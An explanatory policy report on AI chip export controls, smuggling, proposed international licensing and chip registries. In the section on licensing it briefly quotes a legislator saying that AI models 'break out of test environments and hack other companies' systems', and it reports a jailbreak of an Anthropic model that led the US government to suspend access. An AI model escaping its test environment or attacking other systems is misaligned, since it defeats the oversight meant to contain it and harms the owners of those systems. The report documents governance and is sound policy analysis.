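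These states can move faster than Wassenaar, but they share no common text, and a company may face slightly different rules in each country. The American threshold for AI chips is not on the Wassenaar list, and Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, does not belong to any of the groups. An enforcement body for AI could avoid obstruction like Russia's by letting a majority of its members update the list, but large powers might refuse to join without a veto, which is part of what makes the existing groups acceptable to them.

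### American chip controls before November 2026

Export-control lists that rely on a few technical measurements encourage companies to design products that fall just below the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) traces the chip controls to a rule of 7 October 2022, which covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them. At first the rule covered a chip only if it had both high performance and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold them to China legally. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but very fast memory, which suits it to inference.

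In President Biden's last week in office, in January 2025, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with few limits for close allies and caps for most other countries, and it introduced the controls on closed model weights. Companies mostly had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

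Policy towards China then changed repeatedly. The administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. In September BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms they mostly owned. Six weeks later it suspended this rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. In December President Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20.

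BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what American customers received and required the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November.

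### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. American export law applies to things that cross borders, and a chip in a Malaysian data centre doesn't cross one when someone in Beijing uses it over the internet. Grunewald explains that such remote use was generally lawful so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers also flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data to use chips there, planning to take the finished models home.

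The new rule controls the shipment of chips to the data centres that do the renting. The most detailed account is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from a law firm. The rule's main provisions are:

- **Data centres serving Chinese companies.** Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there.
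- **The threshold.** Computing is significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that work together as a unit.
- **Later changes.** The rule still applies if the owner of the chips first serves other customers and takes on Chinese ones afterwards. Putting the chips inside a foreign product does not exempt them, however small their share of its value.
- **Existing services.** Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
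- **Five more countries.** Shipments of advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence whoever the data centre's customers are. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but the seller must report the transaction.
- **Chip factories.** Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.
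- **The diffusion rule.** BIS formally repealed most of it, including the controls on model weights.

Some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period, and the public can comment until 19 January. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the five countries.

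The threshold leaves room for serious work. At about 15,800 TPP each, it takes

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

to reach the limit. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would take a little over five weeks to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use for training. They could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, so the rule should make those much harder to rent. It would do less to prevent inference, because a company could rent just under the limit from many unconnected data centres.

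Another gap is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Remote Access Security Act, which would control remote access directly, passed the House of Representatives in January but is not yet law. The new rule also contains claims about the legality of past rentals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable, so lawsuits may follow.

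Sellers reacted at once, according to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related data centres. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. These are early signs that the rule is raising the cost of renting to Chinese companies, though it is too soon to know how many will find other suppliers.

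### How many chips got through

Researchers look for signs of smuggling in mismatched trade records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If a server with eight AI chips costs about $400,000, the $3.2 billion gap would be 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips.

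Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan. The value of servers that China records as Taiwanese is 75 times what Taiwan records sending there. Most of this gap could be innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they went next, so a server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone. At $400,000 per server, that would be about 220,000 chips.

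Nanos and colleagues estimate that, across all routes, restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this is equivalent to roughly a million H100s. The figure comes from a private database that SemiAnalysis sells to clients, and outsiders cannot check it. Public customs data would account for less than a third of the total. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-export from the United States.

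*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace chips to China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. According to Epoch AI, American prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company. Grunewald writes that the Bangkok firm said to have received the chips would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, while Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

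The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba and others, shows how hard it is to settle such suspicions. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the rest in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. A seller is poorly placed to inspect its own customer, and location checks built into the chips might have shown where they were without relying on either company.

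Politics also hampered the investigation. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to the list on 23 November.

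Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The controls were therefore much weaker in practice than on paper before November. They still forced Chinese companies to pay middlemen, depend on chip rental companies abroad and risk losing their supply, as some now have.

### What the controls have slowed

Export controls have had their clearest effect on chip manufacturing. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China. These machines are far easier to control than chips because they are enormous and only one company makes them, in small numbers. Without them, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC cannot fit as many transistors onto a chip as TSMC can. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's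 6 million, and that its newest chip is about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less new computing power than Nvidia in 2026.

Huawei is expanding quickly and has found some ways to compensate for its weaker chips. It connects thousands of them into one system, makes each chip physically larger, and plans to stack processors in layers by 2030. But Nvidia is improving too, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030. For now, Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that it had postponed selling its AI chips abroad.

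Satellite images show the shortage at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted and measured the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat it could shed, and hence how much power its computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that the machinery was running, and they judged three of the four buildings to be in operation.

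Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger therefore has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and would have only about an eighth even at the top of the interval. This comparison measures concentration in a single place, which matters for the largest training runs. It does not measure national totals, and it is little evidence of how many chips Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

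Electricity and buildings have not been a bottleneck for China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 facilities and put the capacity of all Chinese data centres, for AI and everything else, at over 24 gigawatts. That is more than 40% of the 56 gigawatts the United States will have by the end of 2026. China's AI computing power is a much smaller fraction of America's, which suggests that China lacks chips.

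The controls have not kept Chinese models far from the frontier. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. Its developer may have had restricted chips, so the small gap is not strong evidence that computing power is unimportant. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed, or if they had worked.

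Rhodium Group estimated what might happen next under two American policies. In one, the administration makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces the limits on remote access and smuggling strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of all that is available to Chinese companies:

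| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement widens the gap whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly. However, opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that tighter limits will themselves speed up Chinese production. If they are right, we should compare slow growth under the lenient policy with fast growth under the strict one. The strict policy would then produce a larger lead for a few years, but by 2030 the gap would be fivefold under either policy. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two.

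Chinese commentators partly agree with both sides. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, accepts that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for some time. He names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. Other analysts quoted in the article expect the halt in H200 shipments to push companies towards Chinese chips, which can already handle much of the work of running existing models. China's commerce ministry firmly opposed the November rule, saying it interfered in normal trade and destabilised supply chains.

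### Holding back a rival or protecting a shared limit

Governments can use the same export-control list either to keep a rival behind or to stop outsiders from undercutting a limit that the enforcing countries have themselves accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention does the second by forbidding its parties to sell certain chemicals to states that have not joined. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would do the same for AI chips.

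The purpose of an export control is usually clear from what a buyer must do to get the item. Under Belfield's plan, a country could buy chips if it applied safeguards to its own large training runs. Under the November rule, whether a licence is needed depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, however careful the company is with its models. The rule's declared aim, in a passage Johnson quotes, is to stop companies from "countries of concern" using American chips to train advanced models. The United States has not accepted a matching limit on its own companies.

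Using export controls against a rival makes a shared limit on AI harder to negotiate and enforce. China has reason to suspect that any American proposal to cap training is another attempt to keep it behind, especially if the cap takes effect while the United States is far ahead. The controls also give China a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, which would eventually remove the few chokepoints that make AI hardware easy to monitor. And when the United States relaxes its controls in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue or a truce over rare earths, it becomes harder to believe that they were ever meant to prevent danger.

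Supporters of tight controls reply that a shared limit is impossible without them. Rhodium Group attributes this argument to Anthropic and others who expect AI systems to begin designing their own successors within months. If that step is powerful and dangerous enough to justify speed limits, they argue, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. A large lead would give American companies time to be careful, and the offer to lift the controls would give China a reason to agree.

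This is a reasonable argument for the controls, but it depends on the United States using its lead to slow down. So far it has made no commitment to do so, and China would be unwise to count on one. In Stafford and Trager's model of a technology race, the leader offers to share only while the laggard is close enough to be a threat, so controls that worked too well could also remove the American motive to bargain.

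*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for letting Chinese companies rent chips outside China instead. It argues that the United States could monitor what they did and cut them off almost instantly, and that they would have slightly less reason to buy Chinese chips. Renting abroad could help enforce a shared limit, because chips in a Malaysian data centre are easier to inspect than chips in Inner Mongolia. But the Megaspeed affair suggests that the claim about monitoring is optimistic. If officials could not find out which warehouse the chips were in, they were unlikely to know what anyone was training on them. Renting would serve a shared limit only if the data centres had to identify their customers and report large training runs.

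If the United States and China agreed on a limit, each would need to stop its own companies from supplying countries that had not joined the agreement. An American export-control list alone would leave those countries free to buy chips from Huawei. Huawei has none to spare now, so China would give up few sales by adopting a matching list. It would give up more if Huawei's production caught up with demand in China.

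## Who would need a licence, and who would grant it?

An export licence covers a single sale across a border. Governments could also require a licence to train a model, release it, run a data centre or work as an AI developer. A treaty would have to settle which of these activities need a licence, and whether an international body or each government grants it.

### What a licence could cover

| What needs a licence | What the applicant must show | When the decision falls |
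|---|---|---|
| Training run | Planned FLOP, data and method, and security for the weights | Before training |
| Release | Test results and working safeguards | After training, before outsiders get access |
| Data centre | Location, chips, customers and security | Before it opens or expands |
| Developer | Competent staff, secure systems and sound safety procedures | Before its first large project, then at each renewal |
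| Shipment | The buyer's identity and intended use | Before the goods leave the country |

An authority that decides before training can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but it has very little evidence because there is no model to test yet. It has to judge the planned training by its size and method, as the staff would under MIRI's draft treaty. An authority that decides before release can test the finished model, but the developer may already have been using it internally for months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs complaining that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A licence for release comes too late to prevent that, unless the law also counts the developer's own use of a model as a release.

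A data centre's licence could oblige its owner to identify customers and report large training runs. A developer's licence covers everything the company makes, so losing it is a severe penalty. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. Aviation regulators deal with this kind of problem by separately approving the design of an aircraft, the airline that flies it and the pilots.

### Who would decide

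An international authority could license developers directly. MIRI's draft comes close, as the United States and China would jointly approve medium-sized training runs. Every company would meet the same standard, and no government could be lenient with its own companies. But foreign officials would see some of the companies' most valuable secrets, and a rival government could stall an application for its own advantage.

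Direct licensing by an international body has few precedents. One is the International Seabed Authority, which gives states and companies contracts to explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The United States never joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for the same seabed, and a Canadian company whose subsidiaries already held contracts from the Authority applied for an American permit.

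The main alternative is for states to license companies while an international body checks the states. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would work like this:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies.
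3. The IAIO examines the state's oversight and certifies the state if it is good enough. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states AI chips.

After some lead time, the IAIO could make these trade barriers a condition of certification. A state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. Punishing a violator usually harms the state that does it, so each state hopes that others will do it. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, states would instead have to coordinate to *avoid* enforcing the rules.

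National regulators could also respond to violations quickly without showing company secrets to foreigners. A poor country could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf. The scheme's largest gap is that it excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect agreement on military limits to take longer. Until then, a government could exempt a dangerous project from the scheme by taking it over.

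Governments could instead license only trade, as they already do with chips. This would need the least new law, but a country that makes its own chips could train whatever it liked. The treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals and narcotics combine trade licences with limits on what each country may make or use.

### Permits for refrigerants and morphine

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It limits how much of them each party may produce and consume, and defines consumption as

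consumption = production + imports − exports

A government can therefore work out its total without following the chemicals to their users.

From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also had to ban imports of certain products containing CFCs from non-parties. A country outside the treaty therefore lost suppliers or customers for CFCs unless it proved that it met the treaty's limits anyway. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. The trade rules were only partly responsible, because manufacturers had also found substitutes and a special fund paid for poorer countries to switch.

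Licences came later, in response to smuggling. By the mid-1990s traders were bringing large quantities of new CFCs into the United States and Europe, often labelled as recycled material. In 1997 the parties agreed to license their imports and exports, so officials could compare exporters' records with importers'. Licensing did not help with factories that never applied for a licence. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years. Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a Chinese crackdown. Air sampling could not detect secret AI training in this way.

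The ozone treaty also illustrates a weakness in the IAIO plan. The treaty's parties considered banning imports that non-parties had made with CFCs but that contained none, such as electronics cleaned with them, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer would find it even harder to tell whether an uncertified country's AI had helped to design a shirt or write a car's software. A ban on importing AI services from such countries, or on exporting chips to them, would be much easier to apply.

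The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs controls trade in medicines such as morphine far more tightly:

1. Each government estimates how much of each drug its country will need in the coming year. It sends the figures to the International Narcotics Control Board in Vienna, which can query them and sets its own for any country that sends none.
2. An importer gets an import permit from its own government and passes it to the exporter.
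3. The exporter's government checks the permit, makes sure that the sale fits within the importing country's estimate, and issues an export permit.
4. One copy of the export permit travels with the drugs and another goes to the importing government.
5. When the drugs arrive, the importing government returns the permit, marked with the quantity it received.
6. Both governments report their trade to the Board, which looks for discrepancies.

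In the 1920s European drug factories supplied much of the world's illegal morphine and heroin through ordinary trade. Paired permits, which began under earlier treaties, largely closed that route, and little is now diverted from legal international trade. Traffickers turned instead to illegal poppy fields and secret laboratories. The permits did nothing to prevent the American opioid epidemic, which began with pills that companies made legally and doctors prescribed. The Board cannot lower a government's estimate without that government's consent, so a country that allows too much at home can import or make too much. Many poor countries have a chronic shortage of morphine for people in pain, partly because of burdensome controls.

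Paired permits would be useful for AI chips because officials could trace a gap like the one between Chinese and Malaysian trade records to particular shipments. But this works only if the importing government wants to prevent diversion. Almost every government wants to prevent the diversion of morphine, but China's has no reason to tell Washington about restricted chips that reach its companies.

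### Auditing governments

Trager and colleagues took their model from three bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and banking mainly by checking governments.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards, and since 1999 it has audited how well each member state enforces them. Auditors examine a country's aviation laws, the staff and powers of its regulator, how it licenses airlines, and whether it follows up on problems. ICAO publishes serious concerns but cannot ground airlines, so other governments decide whether to keep letting the country's airlines in. In 2015 its auditors found that Thailand had been licensing airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the United States downgraded its own rating of Thailand, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand then re-examined its international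 airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

A regulator can score well in audits and still miss a dangerous product. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The American regulator, which scored well in ICAO's audits, had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and most other governments had relied on its approval. Under an IAIO, other countries would similarly depend on American regulators to judge American models.

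Shipowners can also choose which country registers a ship, and therefore which government is responsible for its safety, and some choose lenient countries. The International Maritime Organization has required audits of its member states since 2016, but much of the pressure comes from ports. Port authorities inspect foreign ships, detain unsafe ones and publish rankings of the countries that registered them. Hundreds of ageing tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil, some under false flags, avoid most of this pressure by staying away from strict ports. AI companies could also move to lenient countries, so certified states would need to check foreign models when companies offer them to customers there, as ports check foreign ships.

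The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, has the harshest method. Experts from other countries evaluate each government's laws and how well they work. A country with serious gaps goes on a "grey list" and agrees to a plan for fixing them. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a "black list", and FATF asks other countries to take measures against them. Even grey-listing is costly, because banks become warier of customers in the listed country. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

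Many governments have changed their laws to get off FATF's grey list, but criminals still launder enormous sums, partly because passing a law is easier than enforcing it. FATF has also been gentler with powerful countries. Its 2016 evaluation found that the United States did not comply with the standard on revealing who owns companies, but FATF never put it on the grey list. An AI body would have to be willing to refuse certification to the United States or China, which would be much harder than refusing it to Thailand.

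### The American restrictions of June 2026

A certification scheme would depend on national regulators. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, has no law requiring a licence to release a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that developers did not have to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

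Ten days later the government restricted two models anyway, using export-control law to forbid Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company therefore had to switch both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so a trade rule could force a company to withdraw a product at home.

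Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the government's letter gave no details. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the government had published no standard that the models had to meet.

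On 26 June, officials let some American companies use Mythos again, and OpenAI gave a new model a limited release (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Criticism grew as the White House pressed for limits on the latest models, according to Combs (2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*). By 1 July, the Commerce Department had allowed both Anthropic models to return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

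The episode shows that a government can stop a release within hours. It is a poor model for a licensing system because the company had no criteria to satisfy beforehand. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

In late September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president presented them as an alternative to regulating the companies, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord is not binding (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026). Its first deadlines came in December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and take further steps in January, including standards for controlling their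 models, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

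| Bill | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

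The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is the only true licensing law of the three. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

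The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, would license the organisations that assess developers, not the developers. An assessor would have to prove its independence from the industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

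Only "very large" developers would need these assessments, meaning those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory with huge investments but nothing to sell would escape them, however large its models. The bill's compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, has a similar weakness. Officials would review it at least every two years but could only raise it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with

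10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and the law would not cover the new model at all.

US states have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

### European and Chinese duties

The European Union does not license general-purpose models either. Its AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. They must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, impose fines and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. These rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so it can regulate American developers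 without America's agreement.

China has something closer to a working licence. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Companies have registered hundreds of services this way. But the tests concentrate on political and other forbidden content, and a company that uses a model only internally is exempt. China therefore has officials who have experience approving models before release, but they would need very different tests to limit dangerous AI.

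### Would licensing work for AI?

Licensing can protect established companies, which tend to know the regulators well and can afford lawyers and auditors that a newcomer cannot. Tech Policy Press objects that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for binding standards written by the government and for mandatory, independent audits. High thresholds would also spare small companies, but they create loopholes like those in the FRONTIER Act.

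Politicians can capture a licensing system too. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) warns that the administration is susceptible to outside interests, and a president could use licences to reward friendly companies. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help. International audits like ICAO's would also help, because foreign auditors have less reason to favour an American company or fear an American president.

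Licensing delays matter more for AI than for most products. The best downloadable model was 93 days behind the best public closed ones in early December, so a 30-day review would use up about a third of that lead. Regulators could shorten the wait by starting their tests during training. They would also have to decide whether a missed deadline counts as approval, which would let dangerous models through when the regulator is understaffed, or as refusal, which would let one stubborn official stop a company. National regulators could probably decide faster than an international authority whose American and Chinese inspectors both had to agree.

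Even a fast regulator needs reliable tests. In comments on a blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that methods for evaluating loss of control, and a body of certified assessors, "do not yet exist" and will take years to build. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) wants decisions to rest on verifiable evidence, but much of that evidence still has to come from these tests. Repeated applications make the weakness worse. Suppose that a test wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in ten, and that the developer makes small changes and reapplies after each failure. If the results are independent, the chance of a pass within seven attempts is

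1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

Regulators could limit the number of attempts, or insist that the developer explain what was wrong and how it fixed it.

A good model must also be able to meet the standard. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that required this would stop all releases. Supporters of a moratorium might welcome that, but a legislature that wants one should vote for it openly. Under the July FRONTIER text, the test is instead whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Nobody can calculate that with any precision, and a national regulator may give little weight to risks that fall on foreigners. But the case for licensing does not depend on perfect tests, because a regulator can still require secure storage of the weights, access for inspectors and a working way to shut a model down. These are all easier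 to check than what the model might do.

A licence has no direct effect on developers in countries that do not require one. The trade barriers that Trager and colleagues propose would hurt a company that wanted to sell to certified countries, but not one that gives its models away. Refusing to sell chips would be more effective against most of these countries, but not against China. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has an estimated computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, in about 36 days.

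## Can AI chips be registered and accounted for?

An inspector cannot enforce a limit on AI chips without knowing who has them. No government keeps a complete list, and the Megaspeed case showed that even Nvidia can struggle to find tens of thousands of chips it has sold. A registry would record who holds each chip and where.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A registry could follow each chip through its life:

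1. The factory gives the chip an identity that is very hard to change. Anyone can swap a printed serial number, so a secret cryptographic key built into the silicon is better. H100s already have one. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the signature shows which chip replied.
2. The packaging company reports the finished chip, and the registry opens an entry with its model, owner and address.
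3. At each sale, the old and new owners both report the change. The registry updates the entry only if their reports match.
4. Inspectors periodically compare the entries with the chips in the building.
5. When a chip wears out, its owner destroys it in front of a witness, and the registry closes the entry.

The witness matters because AI hardware often breaks down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. If owners could declare chips broken without a witness, they could sell working ones as scrap.

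Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 registered chips and its owner has secretly removed 320. If an inspector picks *n* entries at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − 320/10,000)ⁿ

which reaches 95% when *n* is about 92. With 100,000 chips in the building, the inspector would have to check about 935. The built-in keys would stop the owner from borrowing chips from elsewhere to fill the gaps. The inspector would also need to disconnect the servers from the network, or a missing chip could sign its reply from another building.

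None of this reveals what the chips are doing, which inspectors would have to find out in other ways.

### Why start with chips?

| What to register | What the register would help to find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Factories that could make undeclared chips | No help with chips already made |
| AI chips | Missing or undeclared computing power | Chips are small and easy to move |
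| Data centres | Sites that could do large training runs | Small sites can work together |
| Large training runs | Work that needs permission | Developers have to declare them |
| Model weights | Holders of dangerous models | Anyone with the file can copy it |

The most advanced lithography machines would be the easiest to register, because they need so much servicing that their maker, ASML, knows where they are. A register would make it hard to run a secret factory for advanced chips, but it would not show where a factory's chips had gone.

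Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor both chips and data centres, but expect a focus on chips to be more reliable. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training will let many sites work together on one training run. Chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and only a few companies make them.

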